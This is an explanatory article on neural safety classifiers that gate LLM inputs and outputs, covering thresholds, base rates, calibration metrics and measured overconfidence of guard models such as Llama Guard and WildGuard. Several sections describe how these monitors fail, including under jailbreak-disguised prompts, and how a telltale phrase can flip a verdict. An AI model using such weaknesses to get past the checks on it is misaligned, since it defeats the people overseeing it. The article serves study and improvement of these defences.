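# Neural classifiers as safety gates: calibration, adversarial weakness and structured decision heads

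## How a neural safety gate reaches a decision

A safety gate is a component that decides whether an AI system may process a request, return an output or take an action. Companies place gates around large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots and software agents, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not by itself stop determined users. Some gates inspect the user's prompt before the model processes it, some inspect the model's answer before it reaches the user, and others inspect the model's internal activity in between. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), describes all of these gates as one function that returns either "allow" or "block". If the result is "block", a stock refusal replaces the model's answer.

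A safety gate can be a set of hand-written rules, such as a list of forbidden phrases, but most gates on current systems are neural classifiers. The classifier gives the input a numerical score and compares it with a cut-off, called the threshold. A neural classifier that does this for text is called a guard model, and is often a fine-tuned language model.

### From text to verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's wireless network, and LeanGuard checks the request. LeanGuard is a guard model with 395 million parameters, which Na (2026) trained on 127,465 labelled conversations in the paper *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* The software first splits the text into at most 512 tokens (words and fragments of words). The encoder, which makes up nearly all of the network, then mixes information among the tokens and condenses the whole text into one vector of about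 a thousand numbers, called the representation. The last part of the classifier, the decision head, works only from this vector, so the vector must contain everything about the request that the gate is to take into account.

The simplest decision head, and a very common one, is linear. It multiplies each number in the representation x by a learned weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

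p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sum inside the brackets is the logit. A logit of 0 gives p = 0.5, a logit of 3 gives about 0.95 and a logit of −3 gives about 0.05. Geometrically, the head defines a flat surface in the space of representations, and p depends only on which side of it a text falls and how far away. The encoder has to do any more complicated sorting of harmful from harmless text. LeanGuard applies three linear heads to the same vector, one for harmful requests, one for harmful replies and one for whether the reply complied or refused.

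Guard models built on generative LLMs answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* that a score can be obtained by converting the logits of the possible label words into probabilities that add up to 1. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a recent guard model with 3 billion parameters that answers a yes/no question written by the operator, such as "Does this content promote violence?" Its score is exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)), where z_yes and z_no are the logits for "yes" and "no", and the threshold is 0.5. Dividing top and bottom by exp(z_yes) turns this into sigmoid(z_yes − z_no). Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's final representation, so their difference is too, which makes the score equivalent to the output of a linear head followed by a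 sigmoid.

Some gates have no encoder of their own. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the hidden states that Google's Gemini model already computes while processing a prompt, so the gate adds very little computation. Their simplest probe applies one set of weights to the hidden state of every token and averages the results. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses a linear head of the same form on the internal states of LLM agents, and fits w and b to labelled examples by logistic regression, the standard statistical method for this formula.

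The gate then turns the score into an action, using rules that the operator can change without changing the network. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a guard for prompts in Bangla that refuses when the unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends a prompt to review when no class has a probability above 0.55, and allows the rest. A second profile of the same classifier refuses at 0.35, so only that profile refuses a prompt with a score of 0.40.

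### Error rates and the base rate

The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that the gate lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and adds false alarms. In production, operators often fix a small false-alarm rate first and then measure how many harmful inputs the gate still catches, which is how Na frames the problem. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of gates for Anthropic's Claude models, block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots.

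A gate's false-alarm rate depends on the harmless inputs used to measure it, so a single figure means little without a description of those inputs. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.71% of legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

Even with both rates in hand, an operator looking at a flag does not yet know how likely it is to be correct. That depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are harmful:

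share of correct flags = (catch rate × base rate) / (catch rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a gate that catches 95% of harmful exchanges and raises false alarms on 0.1% of harmless ones will be correct in about 9% of its flags. In a million exchanges, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would leave the share of correct flags at about 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to about 49%.

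Base rates this low do occur. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thinking, though it warns that both figures may change materially as measurement improves. These figures cover crises, so a gate for misuse would need its own base rates. OpenAI compares detecting such messages to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

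Test sets usually contain a much higher share of harmful inputs than real traffic, which makes a gate's alerts look more reliable than they will be in use. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of monitors for rogue agents, calculates that when 8.1% of cases are rogue, 60% of the alerts from its best monitor are correct. That monitor has a catch rate of 95.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. If 1 case in 10,000 were rogue, about one in 590 of its alerts would be correct. The area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), a popular summary of classifier quality, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It does not reflect this drop because it does not depend on the base rate, the share of inputs that are harmful. In a hypothetical deployment in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), the share of correct flags varies more than tenfold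 with the base rate while the detector's ROC AUC stays the same.

### Where to put the threshold

A gate whose flags are right 9% of the time may be worth having or may be a nuisance, depending on what each kind of error costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold that follows from the costs, and Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, set out the derivation in a few lines. Let p be the probability that an input is harmful, C_miss the cost of letting a harmful input through and C_fa the cost of blocking a harmless one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fa, and allowing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper once p exceeds

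C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/100, or 0.01. The gate should then block many inputs that are very probably harmless. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. A threshold of 0.5, as in *Shieldstral*, suits a well-founded probability only when the two errors are equally bad. The ratio between the two harms is easy to confuse with a probability. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, sets the threshold at 1/5 when a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, but the formula gives 1/6.

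Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic and 5 on misses. These weights apply to rates, not to single errors, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, one miss would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms, even though the weight on misses is smaller.

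The formula works only if p matches the true probability that a request is harmful. Suppose the threshold is 0.01, which treats one missed harmful request as being as bad as 99 false alarms. If a request scores 0.001 but 5% of requests like it are in fact harmful, the gate lets it through. The expected loss, measured in false alarms, is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, compared with 0.95 for blocking it. A thousand such requests would include 50 harmful ones, and the gate would let them all through without marking any as doubtful.

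### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. For a calibrated safety gate, one in twenty inputs with a harm score of 0.05 should be harmful.

A reliability diagram makes the comparison visible. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and plots, for each bin, the share of correct predictions against the confidence. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

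ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here n is the number of predictions, B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, acc is the share of those predictions that are correct, and conf is their mean confidence. If 900 of 1,000 verdicts have a mean confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other 100 have a mean confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.60, the ECE is 0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.122, usually written 12.2%.

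The ECE can be misleadingly small for a gate with a very low threshold. Confidence in this formula is the probability the classifier assigns to its own verdict, so a harm score of 0.001 counts as 0.999 confidence in "harmless", and a harm score of 0.05 counts as 0.95. With ten equal bins, both fall into the top one. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 10,000, one exchange in a thousand has the mistaken score of 0.001 from the example above, and every other score is exact. Half of all harmful traffic then has the mistaken score and passes the gate, but the ECE is only about 0.005%. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for high-risk uses, but with bins this wide it would not reveal the fault either.

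The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean of (p − y)² over all inputs, where p is the classifier's score and y is 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a harmless one. Lower is better. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses it as a check on the ECE, together with the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln of the probability the classifier gave to the true label. The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood differ most on confident mistakes. If a harmful input's score drops from 0.05 to 0.001, its squared error rises only from 0.90 to 0.998, while its negative log-likelihood rises from 3.0 to 6.9.

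Calibration is different from the ability to rank harmful inputs above harmless ones. If 1 in 10,000 inputs were harmful, a gate that scored every input 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero and an excellent Brier score, but it would be useless because it could not tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. Conversely, squaring every score of a calibrated gate would make its probabilities wrong without changing the order of the inputs or the ROC AUC. Guard models show a milder form of this difference. In the comparison in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Qwen3Guard had the best average on a ranking measure but did worse on the Brier score and negative log-likelihood than LLaDA-Guard, the model the paper introduces.

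An accurate ranking is enough for a gate if one searches for the best threshold on labelled data, as Ling and Sheng point out. Elkan recommends something similar for classifiers that rank well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. But the threshold suits only the traffic used in the search and the seriousness assigned to each kind of error, and at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 it takes about a million labelled exchanges to collect 100 harmful ones. A single threshold is also not enough when a miss does more harm on some requests than on others.

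Calibration also holds for a particular population. Elkan proved that when only the base rate changes, the odds of a correct probability, p / (1 − p), must be multiplied by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. If a score of 0.99 is correct on a test set where half the inputs are harmful, it corresponds to a probability of 0.0098 in traffic where 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, which is just below the threshold of 0.01.

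### Changed inputs and structured heads

Elkan's correction assumes that harmful inputs have become rarer or more common but otherwise look the same as before. Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between the inputs a classifier was trained or tuned on and those it receives in use. For example, the averaging probe of Kramár and colleagues, trained on short prompts, missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of attacks in very long prompts. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately changed to make the classifier err while keeping the input's meaning or effect the same.

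Inspecting the linear head is of limited use against either problem, because its weights are visible but the numbers they multiply have no names. A structured decision head is limited to a form that people can read, edit or prove properties of, such as rules, named concepts or a monotone function (one whose score never falls when a risk signal rises). The phrase is a descriptive label for a family of designs, not an established term. Such a head replaces only the last step of the classifier. A neural encoder still processes the text first, and the rules or concepts apply to the representation it produces.

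## Why neural classifiers become overconfident

A classifier is overconfident when its predictions are right less often than its probabilities imply. Some causes lie in how developers train the network and read its scores. Others appear only after deployment, when the gate receives traffic that differs from its training data.

### Training keeps raising the scores

Most neural classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is another name for the negative log-likelihood. For one example whose correct label is "harmful" and whose logit is z, the loss is

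ln(1 + e^(−z))

The loss is 0.049 at a logit of 3, 0.0025 at 6 and 0.000006 at 12. It never reaches zero, so a larger logit always lowers it further. Suppose a linear head already puts every training example on the correct side of its decision surface. Doubling w and b changes none of the verdicts, but it doubles every logit and so lowers the loss on every example. Training therefore keeps enlarging the weights until it ends or something counteracts the growth, such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

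On new data, the same loss penalises inflated scores. If 80% of a group of similar inputs are harmful, giving them all a score of 0.8 produces an average loss of 0.50, while a score of 0.99 produces 0.93. As Guo and colleagues point out, the expected loss is lowest only when the network outputs the true probabilities. But a large network can distinguish its training examples and memorise each label, so it can push every training score towards 0 or 1. It then gives similarly extreme scores to new inputs, including some that it misclassifies.

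Guo and colleagues demonstrated the effect on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, an older design with 5 layers, had an ECE of 4.85%, while a much more accurate ResNet with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.53%. Calibration also worsened when they made networks deeper or wider, reduced weight decay, or added batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. They did not claim to have proved that these changes cause miscalibration, but one of their training runs shows how it can develop. Late in the run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log-likelihood got worse, so a developer who chose the most accurate version of such a network would also get inflated confidence scores.

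Newer image classifiers can be highly accurate without being overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which lack a ResNet's convolutions, were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Within most families, larger models had somewhat higher calibration errors, but the differences between families were too large for size to explain.

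### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Many guard models are fine-tuned LLMs, so part of their calibration may come from the original LLM. A base LLM, trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text, is often well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence in those cases would reduce its loss on new text. Pretraining should lead to such a simple improvement, provided the model can predict, before answering, how likely it is to give each answer.

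To test this, they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and compared the share of answers in the largest group with how often that answer was correct. Nearly all base models that answered directly, from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, were well calibrated. Many models trained further to follow instructions were overconfident.

Reinforcement learning can produce overconfidence because it usually rewards correct answers rather than accurate probabilities. Suppose a request has a 60% chance of being harmful, and a model answers "harmful" with probability q. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, the expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q. This is highest when the model always answers "harmful", so training pushes q towards 1 even though the true probability is 0.6. Under cross-entropy, the best value of q would be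 0.6. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also notes that reward-trained models tend to put most of their probability on a single output.

Experimental results are consistent with the arithmetic. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with rewards for correct answers to mathematical problems. The model's reasoning improved, but its average confidence also rose, and one measure of its calibration error increased from 0.312 to 0.362. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models state their confidence with each answer and added a Brier score to the reward. This improved calibration, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse.

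The evidence on supervised fine-tuning, which uses cross-entropy on example answers, is less consistent. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. However, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, report that calibration deteriorated significantly after instruction tuning in various open models. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found the same in every language it tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data. One possible reason for the deterioration is that fine-tuning sets are small enough to memorise. Many developers also apply both supervised fine-tuning and preference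 training before release, so comparing a base model with its released version cannot separate their effects.

These studies measured how well models judge answers to questions, so their figures do not transfer directly to moderation. They are most relevant to gates that use a general-purpose chat model as the judge. Such gates may have a further problem if the same model also wrote the text under review. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models are overconfident when they assess their own answers.

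### Inputs far from the training data

Some networks become more confident the farther an input lies from their training data. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x) for an input x. In the simplest case, where the network takes a single number as input, combining these units gives a logit whose graph is made of straight pieces with a finite number of kinks. Beyond the last kink, the logit follows one straight line, so unless that line is flat, the probability approaches 0 or 1 as the input moves farther out.

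For example, suppose the training data lie between 0 and 3 and the network has learned the logit

z = 2 × max(0, x − 1) − 1

At x = 3, the edge of the data, the logit is 3 and the probability is 0.95. At x = 10 the logit is 17, and the network gives the other label a probability of about 4 in 100 million, although it has never received an input near 10. The logit is constant to the left of x = 1, so the probability stays at 0.27 there.

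Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the general result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network with many inputs divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and is linear within each. Any ray from the origin eventually stays in one region, which reduces the problem to one dimension. In almost every direction, confidence in some class then approaches 100%. The proof excludes regions where two classes have identical slopes, which correspond to the flat stretch in the example. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant, which only changes how far out the network becomes almost certain.

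They also tested the result by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Multiplying pushed pixel values outside the valid range for images, but when the researchers moved them back into that range, the networks still classified nearly all of the images with more than 95% confidence.

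The theorem does not cover most guard models, because text prompts cannot be scaled like numeric inputs and transformers are not piecewise linear. A linear head can still become more confident as the representation it reads is scaled up, since a longer vector in the same direction gives a larger logit. Many transformers limit this effect by rescaling the representation to a roughly fixed length before the last layer. A probe that reads hidden states without such rescaling has no built-in limit.

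### Labels that hide disagreement

Whether a prompt is harmful is often a matter of judgement. Suppose seven of ten annotators call a prompt harmful. Datasets commonly record only the majority verdict, in this case a label of 1, known as a hard label. If every such prompt is labelled 1, even a perfectly trained network will score them all near 1. The score correctly predicts the majority verdict but does not reflect that three in ten annotators disagreed, so an operator cannot use it to pick out contested prompts for human review.

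Asking one randomly chosen annotator about each prompt would preserve more information. About 70% of the similar prompts would then have the label 1, and a network that could not memorise them individually would settle near 0.7. Developers can also train on the share of votes itself. For a target t between 0 and 1, the cross-entropy loss is

−[t × ln p + (1 − t) × ln(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest when the predicted probability p equals the target t. If t = 0.7, the best logit is about 0.85. If t = 1, there is no best logit, because the loss keeps falling as the logit increases.

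*ProbGuard* (2026) uses this loss to train a guard that checks answers while a model is still writing them. The guard's training targets are estimates of the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe. These targets reflect uncertainty about how the model will continue, but the loss works equally well with targets based on annotators' votes.

Label smoothing is a cruder substitute that moves every target slightly towards an even split, for example from 1 to 0.95. Huang and colleagues explain why it can preserve calibration during fine-tuning, but they also found that it helps much less in some settings, and they link this to the size of the model's hidden states and vocabulary. Label smoothing also cannot recover the lost votes, because it gives a unanimous verdict and a narrow majority the same target.

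### Probabilities read from two words

An LLM computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands. A guard model that answers in words, such as Shieldstral, computes its score from only the logits of its two label words. The score therefore reflects the ratio between the two words' probabilities but not how likely the model was to use either word. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 2% and "safe" 0.1%, the score is 0.952, the same as if it had given them 95.2% and 4.8%. In the first case, the other 97.9% might belong to words that begin a request for clarification or a remark that the case is unclear.

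The label words also carry a bias. When Liu and colleagues replaced the user's prompt with a single space, the guard model WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%, while one version of Aegis-Guard gave it 29.4%. When they used the single word "unsafe" instead, the probability of "safe" from an early version of Llama Guard dropped from 75.5% to 18.2%. A blank prompt gives no grounds for such different probabilities, so part of a guard's score reflects its training and instructions rather than the text it is checking.

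Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested how much a model's unsafe score depends on the wording of the prompt. Seven general-purpose vision-language models classified the same inputs under 15 differently worded prompts. The standard deviation of an input's unsafe score across prompts averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. With a typical prompt, mean confidence was 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points higher than accuracy. Scoring every input 0.5 would have given a better negative log-likelihood.

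The discarded words do not seem to be the main reason for this instability. When Weng and colleagues instead used the probability of "unsafe" over the full vocabulary, inputs with more variable scores still had more errors in all 14 model and benchmark combinations. The two-word formula hides a sign of uncertainty, but its input logits are already unreliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes the same weakness in language models that judge answers for reinforcement learning, and cites earlier findings that their verdicts also depend on the order of the options.

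### Balanced training data and rare harm

A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated on its training data but still greatly overestimate harm in use. Developers often train guards on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, because a network learns little about harm from data with very few harmful examples. LLaDA-Guard, the model in *Safety Reconstructed*, learned from 40,000 examples, half of them unsafe. It estimates how likely a text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, and uses the logarithm of the ratio of the two as its logit. Applying a sigmoid turns this into the probability of harm only if the two classes are equally common.

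For other mixtures, the score needs Elkan's base-rate correction. Applied to logits, it becomes an addition, with r_train as the base rate in the training data and r_use as the base rate in use:

corrected logit = logit + ln(r_use / (1 − r_use)) − ln(r_train / (1 − r_train))

If half the training examples were harmful but only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful in use, correcting for the difference subtracts 6.91 from every logit. A score of 0.9 (a logit of 2.20) then means about a 0.9% chance that the request is harmful, and a score of 0.999 means a 50% chance.

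In a linear head, the correction changes only the constant b, so it does not change how inputs are ranked. But it greatly magnifies small errors in scores near 1. If the correct score on the balanced data is 0.97 and training has inflated it to 0.999, the error is about 3 percentage points. After correction, the formula returns 50%, while the true probability in use is about 3%.

### Shifts that the base rate does not capture

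The correction does not help when the requests themselves differ from those in training, because the weights may no longer suit them. A classifier gives a large weight to any feature that separated the two classes in training, and that feature adds the same amount to the logit even in a setting where it means something else.

*Safety Reconstructed* illustrates this overconfidence with a harmless prompt that contains the phrase "credit card details". The researchers gave several guards the prompt one word at a time and recorded the probability of "unsafe" after each word. In the guards that generate a verdict word, the phrase largely determined the score, and moving it could reverse the verdict. The paper attributes this to training on a single verdict word, which lets a model succeed by finding a few telltale phrases. LLaDA-Guard, which must also account for the rest of the text, was less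 overconfident, but it also differs from the other guards in its underlying model and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

Calibration also worsens under simple, artificial shifts. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* measured the calibration of classifiers on photographs with added blur, noise and other distortions at five levels of severity. Calibration error generally grew with severity, though more slowly in the newer architectures. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones on the distorted photographs but worse calibrated on clean ones.

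For guard models, a shift can come from the user's prompts or the chatbot's answers. Jailbreak prompts look different from ordinary requests, and a new chatbot may write in a style absent from the guard's training data. Liu and colleagues point out that the answers used to train Llama Guard all came from Llama models, and those used to train Aegis-Guard all came from Mistral. Replacing the chatbot can therefore change the guard's calibration even if the guard itself stays the same.

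### What better training data can change

Keeping every annotator's vote removes the problem with hard labels, as long as enough people label each example. Training on a realistic mix would also remove the base-rate error, but where harm is rare, it takes fewer examples to train on a balanced set and then correct for the base rate. That correction requires a good estimate of how often harm occurs in use.

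*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that more pretraining data did not consistently improve calibration, even though additional labelled examples make memorisation harder. In one family of image models, increasing the pretraining set from 1.3 million to 300 million images raised accuracy, but one network's calibration error after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with both sets.

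Adding unusual examples to the training data works better against overconfidence far from the data, but does not eliminate it. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise images and on the most misleading variations of them. For the CIFAR-10 network, mean confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, equivalent to an even split among ten classes, with no loss of accuracy. Mean confidence hardly changed on photographs of classrooms, which look more like the training images. Multiplying noise by a large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence, although the median factor required rose from 8.1 to 45.3. Removing the effect completely requires a different architecture, such as one whose responses fade with distance from the training examples.

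Better data helps with distribution shift that developers can anticipate. Liu and colleagues found that guards trained on answers from a wider range of models performed better on answers from new models, but a training set cannot include attacks that nobody has devised. Better data also cannot restore the information that the two-word formula discards, or change a reward given only for correct answers.

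## What calibration tests of guard models found

Most of the causes above push guard models towards overconfidence. Liu and colleagues tested this by measuring the calibration of nine guards on twelve public benchmarks. All nine can check a chatbot's answer, and six can also check a user's prompt. Because guards and benchmarks divide harm into different categories, they compared only the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe". They defined a guard's confidence as the probability of the verdict it chose, computed from the probabilities of the two label words. To calculate the ECE, they sorted the verdicts by confidence into 15 bins.

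### Nine guards on ordinary benchmarks

On prompts, the average ECE ran from 14.4% to 28.5%, with large differences between benchmarks:

| Guard | Average ECE over seven prompt benchmarks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 4.4% | 33.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 7.6% | 33.4% |
| Aegis-Guard (permissive) | 22.0% | 8.2% | 59.4% |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive) | 22.7% | 8.0% | 50.5% |
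| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 12.2% | 34.7% |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 9.0% | 68.1% |

For answers, the average across four benchmarks ranged from 11.4% for the guard MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier built for HarmBench, a jailbreak test.

Overconfidence accounts for much of this error. On the 1,725 prompts of the WildGuardMix test set, WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard assigned more than 90% confidence to most of their verdicts. Liu and colleagues found overconfidence in six of the nine guards, but not in MD-Judge or the two Aegis-Guard models. The Aegis-Guard models still had average calibration errors of about 22% on prompts, because the ECE counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

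The make-up of a benchmark also affects the measured ECE. The HarmBench prompt set contains 239 harmful requests and no harmless ones, so a guard's accuracy on it is the share of requests it catches. Llama Guard had its highest ECE there, 68.1%. In an overconfident bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong verdicts. If Llama Guard was overconfident in every bin, it therefore missed at least 68% of the requests. Differences in how often the guards were wrong may explain much of the variation in the table. Some of those errors may come from different definitions of harm, since each benchmark has its own definition and a guard trained on another one can confidently contradict the label.

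### Jailbreaks and unfamiliar chatbots

Liu and colleagues then used 602 HarmBench examples in which various jailbreak methods had disguised the harmful requests. The six guards that check prompts had ECEs of 35% to 69%. On the chatbots' answers to the same requests, the nine guards had ECEs of 12% to 31%. The researchers suggest that jailbreak methods change the prompts more than the answers, which would make it safer to rely on checking the answer during an attack.

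WildGuard was the best of the six on the disguised prompts, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of flags that are correct. Liu and colleagues take this result as a warning that a guard can classify well and still give unreliable probabilities. But overconfidence alone cannot explain the ECE. An F1 score of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfident bins can add no more than that to the ECE. At least 21.5 percentage points would have to come from bins in which WildGuard was less confident than it should have been. The paper does not break down the ECE, so the figure is evidence of poor calibration but not of confident mistakes.

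Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the answer. When the researchers grouped 540 of the answers by chatbot, Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 to 49.4% on answers from Solar. WildGuard's training data included answers from a wider range of models, but its ECE still ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%. These comparisons are rough because each chatbot contributed only 33 to 69 answers. With 60 answers and scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, even a perfectly calibrated guard would have an ECE of about 11% by chance. This chance error is smaller when the scores cluster near 1, as they do for an overconfident guard.

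Some guards make errors in the answer tests because they react to the prompt. Liu and colleagues replaced the chatbot's answer with a single space. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% when the prompt was harmless and 16.4% when it was harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* repeated the comparison with 250 real, safe answers, pairing each with a safe prompt and then an unsafe one. The unsafe prompts raised the share of answers that Qwen3Guard flagged by 42 percentage points, and the share that Llama Guard 4 flagged by 13. They made almost no difference to ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for checking prompts and answers.

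### Correcting the scores after training

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that leave the guard unchanged. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, was the most reliable for answers. They used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, to choose a constant for each guard, then applied it to every other benchmark. This lowered the average ECE on answers for eight of the nine guards, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points.

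Contextual calibration corrects for a guard's bias towards one label word. It measures the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" on a blank input, divides each label's later scores by that label's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. On prompts, it lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. The average ECE of the sixth, WildGuard, rose from 14.4% to 24.1%.

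The size of the correction may explain this. Because WildGuard gives "safe" a probability of 99.5% on a blank prompt, the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, which raises an unsafe score of 1% to 67%. On two benchmarks made up entirely of harmful prompts, WildGuard's ECE fell almost to zero. On the OpenAI Moderation set, where 69% of the prompts are safe, it rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. The correction would therefore work very badly in ordinary traffic, where most prompts are harmless.

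Batch calibration, the third method, estimates the bias from a guard's average score over a batch of unlabelled inputs. The method works badly when the batch is lopsided, because the average then reflects real harm as well as bias. On 100 harmful prompts, batch calibration raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%. None of the three methods brought any guard's average ECE on prompts below 14%.

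### Newer guards

The guards in that study all date from before 2025. *Safety Reconstructed* tested several later ones on seven benchmarks, six with both harmful and harmless inputs and one with only harmless prompts that look suspicious. Its results include both the ECE and the negative log-likelihood:

| Guard | Average ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.33 |
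| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 0.35 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 |

Newer guards were not consistently better calibrated. Llama Guard 4 had a higher ECE than its predecessor and a far higher negative log-likelihood. Its negative log-likelihood was worse than the 0.69 that would result from scoring every input 0.5. Its ECE was unremarkable, which suggests that a limited number of extremely confident mistakes caused most of the high negative log-likelihood. The model that the paper introduces had the best results in the table, and the project's own team chose the comparison.

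ECE figures are also hard to compare across papers, even for the same guard on the same benchmark. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 13.9% for Llama Guard 3 on XSTest, while *Safety Reconstructed* reported 7.7%. The guard's ECE on the OpenAI Moderation set was also about half as large in the later paper. Differences in instructions or binning may explain the gaps.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports a similar average, with a mean ECE of 0.13 for four guards on data that did not overlap with their training sets. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a much lower ECE of 0.043 for a text and image guard that outputs only a label, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.015. A version that reasons before its verdict gave 99.8% of inputs a score of practically 0 or 1, so an operator can change little by moving the threshold. When false alarms were limited to 1%,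 the reasoning guard's catch rate fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

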